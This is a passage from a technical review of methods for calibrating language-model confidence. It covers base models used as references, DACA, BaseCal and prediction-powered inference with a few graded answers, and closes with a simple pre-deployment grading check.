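The theorem has a consequence for self-labelling that Kong and colleagues do not draw. Suppose a developer uses a model's confidence scores as the reference for those same scores. If outcomes occurred at exactly the rates the model reports, both the scores and their reference would be calibrated, so the model is always mutually calibrated with itself, however overconfident it is. The distance δ is therefore zero, and no transformation is guaranteed to help. The circular fits described earlier are a practical form of this result.

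Two confidence signals from the same model can contradict each other. Ni and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's token probabilities on factual questions averaged 0.87, while its vote shares averaged 0.63. If both describe the same answers, at least one is miscalibrated. A developer who took the vote share as the reference would lower the average confidence from 0.87 to 0.63. That would help, but confidence would still be far above the model's accuracy of 31%. The size of the correction depends on which signal the developer assumes is calibrated.

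### Base models as references

Kong and colleagues tested their method on three families of 8-billion-parameter models, with the tuned version as the primary model and the base version as the reference. They used three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, a subset of it called MMLU-Redux with faulty questions removed, and CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question. Each report consisted of an option and a confidence, rounded to a fine grid. They ran both versions on separate unlabelled questions (1,531 for the MMLU sets and 9,741 for CommonsenseQA), recorded how often each pair of reports occurred, and computed the projection from these frequencies. After that, the method runs only the tuned model on new questions. The table gives results on two of the benchmarks, with temperature scaling fitted to correctness labels in the last column.

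| Model and test set | Accuracy: base, tuned | ECE: base | Tuned | Tuned, projected | Tuned, temperature from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, MMLU-Redux | 77%, 83% | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3, CommonsenseQA | 83%, 83% | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| Llama-3.1, MMLU-Redux | 65%, 71% | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.134 | 0.036 |
| Llama-3.1, CommonsenseQA | 71%, 78% | 0.036 | 0.210 | 0.105 | 0.047 |
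| Ministral-3, MMLU-Redux | 76%, 80% | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.022 | 0.045 |
| Ministral-3, CommonsenseQA | 70%, 75% | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.057 | 0.111 |

The projection lowered the ECE by between 47% and 87% and left accuracy almost unchanged. The base model was better calibrated than the tuned one in every row and less accurate in five of the six. In the sixth, Qwen3 on CommonsenseQA, the base model matched the tuned one on accuracy, so a developer who knew this could have used the base model directly.

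The last row is encouraging for the method because the reference was poorly calibrated, yet the projected confidences had less than half its ECE. Llama-3.1 is the weakest case, although its base model had the lowest ECE of the three. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the base model's unusually large share of low confidences, which they consider lower-quality information. A calibrated reference that gives little information about individual questions contradicts little. Projection stops once the contradiction is gone, so it leaves any overconfidence that is consistent with the reference, as in the third row of the investment table.

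A control also shows that the information in the reference matters as well as its calibration. Kong and colleagues shuffled the answer options and used a dummy reference that always gives each option an equal probability. This reference is calibrated by construction, so it meets the theorem's assumption without any labels, but it reduced ECE much less.

### A temperature fitted where two models agree

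Luo and colleagues had earlier used base models in a simpler way. On unlabelled multiple-choice questions, they chose the temperature T that brought the tuned model's probabilities for the answer options as close as possible, on average, to the base model's. This made the tuned models underconfident.

The high T comes from questions on which the two versions choose different options. Suppose a question has two options, and the tuned model gives "Yes" 0.95 while the base model gives it 0.30. Raising T lowers 0.95 towards 0.5 but never below it, so the best T for this question is infinite. Averaging over many questions gives a finite value, but each such disagreement raises it. Luo and colleagues state that the best T is infinite for any number of options if the base model gives the tuned model's choice less than an equal share. With three or more options, that condition is not enough. For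 example, if the tuned model's logits are 2, 1 and −3 and the base model's probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the best T is about 4.2. Their measurements still support the general point, since T climbed steadily to a high value when they fitted it to disagreements alone.

Even if adjusting T could make the tuned model's confidences match the base model's exactly, the tuned model would be miscalibrated when the two models differ in accuracy. A calibrated base model's average confidence equals its own accuracy, so if the base model is right 77% of the time and the tuned model 83%, the tuned model would be underconfident by 6 points on average.

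Their method, DACA, fits T only to questions on which both versions choose the same option. The table gives the ECE in percent, averaged over the 57 subjects of MMLU, with a separate temperature for each subject.

| Tuned model | Uncorrected | DACA | Temperature from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.7 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.4 | 8.4 | 8.7 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 16.2 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 12.9 | 7.8 | 8.4 |

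DACA did better than a temperature fitted to correctness labels on three of the four models. But the comparison favors DACA, because MMLU's validation set has only about 27 questions per subject, which is few for fitting to labels of 0 or 1. The base model's probabilities for all the options give more information per question than a correctness label does.

The reference can come from a different family than the model being calibrated, which matters for closed models because their developers seldom give access to the base version. With the small base model Gemma-3-12B as the reference, DACA lowered GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA from 21.2% to 7.0%. The base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B lowered it to 7.8% and 8.0%. The references' own ECEs were 4.4%, 7.0% and 9.5%, respectively, so better-calibrated references gave better results, though the differences were small.

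DACA can also handle free-text answers if both versions judge the tuned model's answer with a "Yes" or "No". The fit then uses the answers on which the two verdicts match. On TruthfulQA this lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 31.0% to 5.2%.

Fitting only on agreements introduces its own bias. An answer that a second model also chooses is more likely to be right than the base model's confidence suggests, so the temperature is probably too high for these questions. The temperature also applies to the disagreements, where the tuned model is right less often. The two errors may partly cancel, but Luo and colleagues do not guarantee this.

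Kong and colleagues tested DACA. Its average ECE over the six combinations in the earlier table was 0.090, compared with 0.069 for projection, 0.177 for the uncorrected models and 0.051 for a temperature fitted to labels. DACA and projection had almost the same average Brier score (0.161 and 0.162). Projection's worst-case guarantee did not make it the better method for every model. DACA did much better on Llama-3.1, with an ECE of 0.045 on MMLU-Redux against projection's 0.134, but it failed on Ministral-3 with CommonsenseQA, where the ECE fell only from 0.169 to 0.167.

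### Scoring a free-text answer with the base model

Both methods so far need a short list of possible answers. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to free text. Hexiang Tan also led the study of self-consistent errors in the last section. The new method aims to avoid relying on the tuned model's own signals, and it comes in two versions.

- **ReEval** gives the tuned model's answer to the base model, reads the probability the base model assigns to each token, and takes the average as the confidence. Every answer therefore needs a pass through a second model of the same size.
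- **Proj** avoids that pass. On unlabelled questions, it learns a linear map from the tuned model's last internal state to the base model's state for the same text. For a new answer, it applies the map and then the base model's final layer, which turns states into token probabilities.

The table shows the ECE averaged over the tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo2-7B. Natural Questions, WebQuestions and SQuAD are sets of factual questions, like TriviaQA.

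| Dataset | Tuned model's token probability | ReEval | Proj | Temperature from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.242 | 0.057 | 0.070 | 0.047 |
| MMLU | 0.204 | 0.041 | 0.058 | 0.143 |
| WebQuestions | 0.399 | 0.181 | 0.195 | 0.078 |
| Natural Questions | 0.483 | 0.264 | 0.286 | 0.084 |
| SQuAD | 0.524 | 0.277 | 0.320 | 0.082 |

ReEval lowered the ECE on all five datasets, by 56% on average, but on three of them it was still between 0.18 and 0.28. Fitting a temperature to labels brought the ECE to about 0.08 on those three. Tan and colleagues use TriviaQA to illustrate that base models are well calibrated, but the other factual datasets suggest that this does not hold for every set of questions.

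Part of the reason may be that base models are attractive for their calibration about their own answers, whereas ReEval uses them to judge another model's answers. A base model can do this poorly when the other model is better informed. The average of token probabilities is also not the probability that an answer is correct, for the reasons given at the start.

Calibration was better with larger models. On TriviaQA, ReEval's ECE fell from 0.112 with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 0.044 with the 72-billion-parameter version. Proj transferred well between datasets, with almost the same average ECE when its training questions came from another factual dataset. In the same test, the ECE of a temperature fitted to labels rose by 0.089 on average, because the temperature was fitted to the model's accuracy on one dataset and that accuracy changed on the next. Proj is trained only to imitate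 the base model, so it reproduces whatever calibration error the base model has on the new questions.

### Reasoning models

Zollo and colleagues tested base models as references for five Qwen3 reasoning models. They measured the base model's probability for the whole response, including the reasoning, and for the final answer without it. The table shows averages over the five models, and its calibration errors are based on squared gaps.

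| Dataset | Calibration error: whole response | Final answer only | 100-sample vote share | AUROC: whole response | Final answer only | 100-sample vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.401 | 0.807 | 0.037 | 0.385 | 0.490 | 0.795 |
| PolyMath | 0.362 | 0.675 | 0.064 | 0.353 | 0.544 | 0.903 |
| SciQ | 0.245 | 0.608 | 0.168 | 0.418 | 0.397 | 0.817 |
| TriviaQA | 0.245 | 0.479 | 0.123 | 0.357 | 0.504 | 0.894 |
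| WebQuestions | 0.136 | 0.346 | 0.204 | 0.429 | 0.480 | 0.718 |

The base models' probabilities had a larger calibration error than the vote share on every dataset except WebQuestions. Their AUROC was below 0.5 in eight of the ten cases, meaning they tended to rank wrong answers above correct ones. The usual calibrators can correct confidence that is too high or too low, but they cannot fix this ranking.

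The error on GSM8K must have included many confidences that were too low. The five models averaged 91% accuracy there, and at that accuracy, confidences that were only ever too high could not produce a squared-gap error above 0.30. For the final answer alone, the likely reason is that the base model sees a question and a number without any working, so it has little basis for recognizing the number as right. For the whole response, Zollo and colleagues suggest that long reasoning chains are unlike the text the base model learned from, so its token probabilities no longer reflect whether the answer is correct. Their results fit this explanation but don't test it directly.

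These results are consistent with the earlier ones, because Tan and colleagues say they did not test complex reasoning, and Kong and colleagues used the probabilities of answer options. Qwen3-8B appears in both sets of results, and the kind of response seems to matter more than the model. Its base model had an ECE of 0.031 on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Redux, but a calibration error of 0.280 and an AUROC of 0.366 when it scored the tuned model's long responses.

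### Checking the reference

The evidence that base models are calibrated is strongest for multiple-choice questions and for short answers on subjects the model knows fairly well. It is weaker for harder factual questions, and for long reasoning the evidence suggests that base models are miscalibrated. A developer with a new task has to decide which of these cases the task resembles, and unlabelled data is not enough to determine this.

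The theorem applies whichever model is assumed to be calibrated. In the investment example, a developer could instead treat the model that gives 10% and 70% as the calibrated one. Projection would then move the constant forecast from 50% to 40%, with the same guaranteed fall of 0.01 in its Brier score. Each guarantee holds under its own assumption, but at most one of the two assumptions can be true. The forecasts show that the two models contradict each other, but the developer has to decide which one to trust and therefore which one to correct.

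Agreement between the two versions is no safeguard either, because a base model and its tuned version share most of their training, and related models often make the same errors. If both give a group of answers 0.9 confidence and only 60% are right, they are mutually calibrated and the projection changes nothing.

Kong and colleagues accept that their method relies on prior knowledge about the reference. Without it, they suggest comparing the calibration of the two models on a small set of labelled questions. They use these labels only to choose the reference, not to fit the correction.

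## Correcting pseudo-labels with a few true answers

The labelled questions that Kong and colleagues suggest for choosing a reference can also correct a calibrator directly. The label bias at a given score is the average of the pseudo-label minus the correctness label, A − Z. A developer can estimate this bias by grading a random sample of the answers and then subtract it, whatever caused the errors. How many graded answers this takes, and how many the pseudo-labels save, depends on how often the two labels differ.

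### Measuring the bias and subtracting it

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the method for scientists who have a few expensive measurements and a machine-learning system that predicts the rest. Here the pseudo-labels are the predictions. Suppose a developer has N answers with pseudo-labels only, and has graded n other answers, drawn at random from the same questions, so that these have both labels. The estimated accuracy is

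(1/N) Σ A − (1/n) Σ (A − Z)

The first sum, over the large set, is the value a calibrator fitted to pseudo-labels would produce. The second, over the graded set, measures the bias. The estimate is right on average no matter how bad the pseudo-labels are, as long as the method that produces them does not use the graded answers.

In the high-score group of the 1,000-answer example, 95% of the answers agree with the vote and 81% are right. Suppose a developer grades 100 of them and finds that 97 agree with the vote and 83 are right. The accuracy estimated from the graded answers alone is 0.83. The measured bias is 0.97 − 0.83 = 0.14, so the corrected estimate is 0.95 − 0.14 = 0.81. The corrected estimate is lower because the sample contains a slightly larger share of agreeing answers than the full group.

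### What 100 true answers give

The standard error is the typical size of the mistake that comes from grading only a sample. For the corrected estimate it is

√( Var(A − Z)/n + Var(A)/N )

and for the graded answers alone it is √(Var(Z)/n). With a very large unlabelled set, the second term disappears. The correction then helps if A − Z varies less than Z does. In the high-score group the variances are 0.140 and 0.154, so it helps a little. In the low-score group they are 0.348 and 0.250, and the correction makes the estimate worse than if the developer had ignored the pseudo-labels.

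Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this problem by giving the pseudo-labels a weight λ:

average Z (graded) + λ × (average A (large set) − average A (graded))

With λ = 1 this is the plain correction, and with λ = 0 it uses the true labels alone. The weight that minimises the standard error is

λ = Cov(A, Z) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(A))

For labels of 0 and 1 and a large N, this weight is the accuracy of the answers labelled 1 minus the accuracy of the answers labelled 0. In the high-score group, 84% of the answers that agree with the vote are right and 20% of those that disagree are, so λ is 0.64. In the low-score group the figures are 64% and 33%, so λ is 0.30. The plain correction beats the true labels alone only when this difference is above 0.5.

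The figures in the table are for 100 graded answers in each group and an unlimited unlabelled set. The last column shows another invented group, with the same accuracy as the high-score group but far better pseudo-labels (1.5% of its answers have false-positive labels and 0.5% have false-negative labels).

| | High score | Low score | Accurate pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
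| Pseudo-labels that are wrong | 16% | 35% | 2% |
| Standard error, true labels alone | 0.0392 | 0.0500 | 0.0392 |
| Standard error, plain correction | 0.0375 | 0.0589 | 0.0141 |
| Standard error, tuned correction | 0.0366 | 0.0477 | 0.0140 |
| True labels needed to match the tuned correction | 115 | 110 | 786 |

An unlimited supply of pseudo-labels is worth 10 to 15 extra graded answers in the first two groups and almost 700 in the third. Pseudo-labels therefore replace many graded answers only when they are rarely wrong.

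The saving in the third column also needs a large unlabelled set. With 600 unlabelled answers, the 100 graded ones would be equivalent to about 400 graded answers instead of 786.

A low rate of wrong pseudo-labels is not enough to improve the estimate either. Suppose 98% of the answers in a group are right and every answer, right or wrong, wins the vote, so every pseudo-label is 1. Only 2% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, but the plain estimate is 1 minus the error rate among the graded answers, which is the accuracy of the graded answers alone. Groups like this are common at the top of the confidence range, where a developer most wants to know the accuracy.

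Grading 100 answers in each group would lower the two-group calibrator's expected ECE from 0.104 to about 0.035 with the true labels alone, 0.037 with the plain correction and 0.033 with the tuned one. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the 200 true labels. About a dozen true labels per group, used alone, would do as well on average as unlimited uncorrected agreement labels.

### Correcting a whole calibrator

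Most raw scores take many values, so a developer cannot grade 100 answers at each one. Platt scaling avoids this because it fits only two numbers, and Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues show how to correct this kind of fit, which statisticians call logistic regression. With z as the logit of the raw confidence and q = σ(az + b) as the calibrated one, a and b have to satisfy two equations:

average of (q − A) over the large set + average of (A − Z) over the graded set = 0

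average of z(q − A) over the large set + average of z(A − Z) over the graded set = 0

The graded answers supply one number to each equation. The first is the average label bias, and the second measures how the bias changes with the score. Neither depends on a or b, so the fit is as easy as an ordinary one. The tuned version multiplies every pseudo-label term by λ and adds the ordinary fit to the true labels with weight 1 − λ. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic show that the problem has no false minima for λ between 0 and 1. With enough data, the result approaches the curve that Platt scaling would find with unlimited true labels. If that curve has the wrong shape for the model, the correction doesn't fix it.

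Correcting only the average bias is less effective, because the bias differs between scores. In the 1,000-answer example, this correction gives the same result as projecting onto a constant reference, so an ECE of 0.043 would remain even with unlimited graded answers.

Another option is to split the answers into groups and correct each group separately. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) used groups to estimate a language model's average performance more precisely. They found that simple groupings can improve the basic method considerably, without any assumption about the automatic labels. For a calibrator, the natural groups are ranges of the raw score. Wider ranges put more graded answers in each group but hide differences in bias within the group.

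*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) also corrects the loss used to fit a calibrator. It keeps the usual formulas for temperature and Platt scaling but replaces the loss on correct labels with one adjusted for weak labels. It derives the adjustment from assumptions about how the weak labels arise, so its success depends on those assumptions being right. For language models, errors in the pseudo-labels come partly from the model's own preferences, and grading a sample measures these errors without a theory of where they come from.

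### Learning how the pseudo-labels relate to the truth

With soft labels such as vote shares, one weight may not be enough. In *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, van der Laan and van der Laan (2026) fit a calibrator from the pseudo-label to the truth on the graded answers, then apply it to the large set and average. In the high-score group, this replaces each 1 with 0.84 and each 0 with 0.20. The average is 0.95 × 0.84 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.81, the true accuracy. For labels of 0 and 1, this is equivalent to the tuned correction. For vote shares it can do better, because isotonic regression can learn, for example, that accuracy hardly changes between shares of 0.3 and 0.6 and then rises quickly. They prove that, with large samples, no other non-decreasing transformation of the score gives a smaller variance than isotonic regression.

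BASC, like the other methods in earlier sections, fits a raw score to the votes. Van der Laan and van der Laan instead fit the votes to the truth, which requires some true labels but removes the bias.

*Prediction-Powered Regression via Calibration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about predicting a quantity from several variables. The value of pseudo-labels depends on how easy it is to learn their relationship to the truth, and biased ones can still help. In an extreme case from the worked example, every answer that agrees with the vote is wrong and every answer that disagrees is right, so all of the pseudo-labels are wrong. A few graded answers would reveal this pattern. With the best weight, −1, the only sampling error left in the estimate comes from the large set.

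But a few graded answers may not be enough to learn the relationship. Only 5% of the high-score answers disagree with the vote, so a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none of them. The estimated covariance is then zero, which makes λ zero, and the tuned estimate safely falls back to using only the true labels. If the sample contains one or two disagreements, λ can be far off, and the guarantee that tuning does no harm holds only for large samples.

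### Experiments and failures

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues tested the plain correction on six scientific problems where they already had all the true measurements. They hid most of these measurements and drew random samples to serve as the labelled set. In every problem, the confidence interval missed the right value when they treated the predictions as true. The table shows how many true labels they needed to establish a finding at the 95% level.

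| Problem | With predictions and correction | True labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structure and chemical modifications | 316 | 799 |
| Share of galaxies with spiral arms | 189 | 449 |
| Gene expression in yeast | 764 | 900 |
| Deforestation in the Amazon | 21 | 35 |
| Health insurance | 5,569 | 6,653 |
| Income | 177 | 282 |

The savings ranged from 15% to 60%. These predictions came from systems trained for the purpose on other data, and a model's votes on its own answers may be much less informative.

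Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic showed the effect of tuning in a simulation. The true values had a standard deviation of 1, and the predictions were the true values plus random noise. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, the plain and tuned corrections were about equally good. At 1, the tuned correction was clearly better than the plain one or the true labels alone. By the formula above, it halves the variance of the true labels alone, while the plain correction doesn't reduce it. At 2, the plain correction has four times the variance of the true labels alone, and the tuned one did about as well as those labels.

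In simulations and on real data, van der Laan and van der Laan found that their calibrated estimates often did better than the plain correction and at least as well as the tuned one. They note that the plain correction averages the pseudo-labels over only the ungraded answers, which can make the estimates less precise when the pseudo-labels are already accurate. For a developer who applies a correction, the tuned or calibrated version is the better choice.

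*Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) applied the method to a related calibration problem. An image classifier gives a set of possible labels for each picture, and the sets must be large enough to miss the right label at most 15% of the time. The experiment used 130 true labels and filled in the rest with the classifier's own top prediction, which was right about 81% of the time. Gradually replacing the wrong pseudo-labels with true labels improved the results significantly, in line with the calculation above.

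Most uses of the method with language models are for evaluation, where a language model acts as a judge and marks thousands of answers, and people mark a few hundred. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares two ways to combine the marks. One subtracts the judge's average bias, as above. The other estimates how often the judge accepts wrong answers (f) and rejects right ones (m), then inverts the formula from the worked example.

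The inversion divides by 1 − f − m, which amplifies noise when the judge is weak. In the high-score group, f is 0.79 and m is 0.01, so the divisor is 0.20. The inversion then behaves like the weighted correction with λ = 5, although the best weight is 0.64. With 100 graded answers, its standard error in this group is about 0.10, compared with 0.039 for the true labels alone. In the low-score group, it is about 0.16, compared with 0.050. Inversion is useful mainly when the developer can measure the error rates on many answers elsewhere and has reason to believe that they carry over.

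*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses the tuned correction to evaluate automatic metrics. When the unlabelled set is large, the correction reduces the number of true labels needed by a proportion equal to the square of the correlation between pseudo-label and truth. In the table of standard errors above, the reduction is 13% for the high-score group, 9% for the low-score group and 87% for the accurate pseudo-labels. A developer can calculate it from about 100 graded answers before deciding whether more votes are worth collecting.

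### The diagnostic set of Kong and colleagues

Choosing which of two models to trust as a reference may take fewer labels than fitting a calibrator. Kong and colleagues estimated how many labels it takes to tell that a base model has a lower ECE than its tuned version. For each sample size, they drew 1,000 random sets of questions from the test data and calculated the difference in ECE on each. They looked for the smallest size at which the base model had the lower ECE in at least 97.5% of the sets. The table gives the average over 1,000 repetitions.

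| Model family | MMLU | MMLU-Redux | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 110 | 159 | 197 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 49 | 78 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 75 | 126 | 750 |

Fewer than 200 labels were enough in eight of the nine cases. The ninth, which had the smallest gap in ECE among those reported earlier, needed 750. That figure is probably too low, because sets of 750 drawn from the same 1,221 test questions share most of their questions and differ less from each other than fresh samples would. Adjusting for this gives roughly 1,900 independent labels.

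The test shows only which model is better calibrated. A base model can be the better calibrated one and still have a large ECE, so the developer also has to check the final confidences.

### A minimal check before deployment

Hand-grading a random sample of high-confidence answers takes little time and tests whether they are correct as often as their confidence implies, which is what matters most to users. This check works for any method covered here, including those that use no labels.

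1. Choose the confidence above which the system will accept answers without review, for example 0.9, and collect the answers above it from questions like those users will ask.
2. Draw 100 of these answers at random.
3. Grade each one against a source other than the model. The grader should not see the confidence or the votes.
4. Compare the fraction that are right with the average reported confidence, and state the error bar.

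If the calibrator reports 0.95 and 81 of the 100 answers are right, the 95% error bar is 1.96 × √(0.81 × 0.19 / 100), or about 0.08. The accuracy is probably between 0.73 and 0.89, so the reported confidence is too high. Even 30 answers could have shown this, because the chance of getting 24 or fewer right would be about 0.3% if the true accuracy were 0.95.

Smaller gaps take more grading. The table shows the error bar for two levels of accuracy.

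| Answers graded | Accuracy 0.81 | Accuracy 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.11 | ±0.06 |
| 100 | ±0.08 | ±0.04 |
| 200 | ±0.05 | ±0.03 |
| 400 | ±0.04 | ±0.02 |

This formula is unreliable when almost every answer is right. For example, it gives an error bar of zero for 100 right out of 100. When all n answers are right, a standard rule puts the error rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is 3% for 100 answers and 10% for 30.

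Most of the uncertainty is about the answers that agree with the majority vote, even though the ones that disagree look more suspicious. In the high-score group, 90 of the 114 wrong answers agree with the vote. Grading 50 answers that agree and 50 that disagree, then weighting them by their shares of the group, gives a larger standard error (0.049) than grading 100 answers drawn at random (0.039). Without the weighting, the estimate would be badly biased. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most corrections for model-graded evaluation assume a sampling plan that does not depend on earlier results, so a developer who chooses what to grade next as the results come in needs a method designed for that.

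A direct comparison like this is also easier to interpret than an ECE computed from the same number of labels. If 100 answers are spread evenly over ten bins, each bin has only ten answers, and a perfectly calibrated model would still have a measured ECE of about 0.10 by chance. The developer could not tell real miscalibration from noise.

If the check fails, the developer can use the graded answers as the small set for the tuned correction, but then needs a new sample to test the corrected calibrator. If it passes, the result holds only for answers above the chosen threshold and for questions similar to those graded. In the earlier example, where students also ask a mathematics tutor about history, the developer would have to grade a separate sample of history answers.
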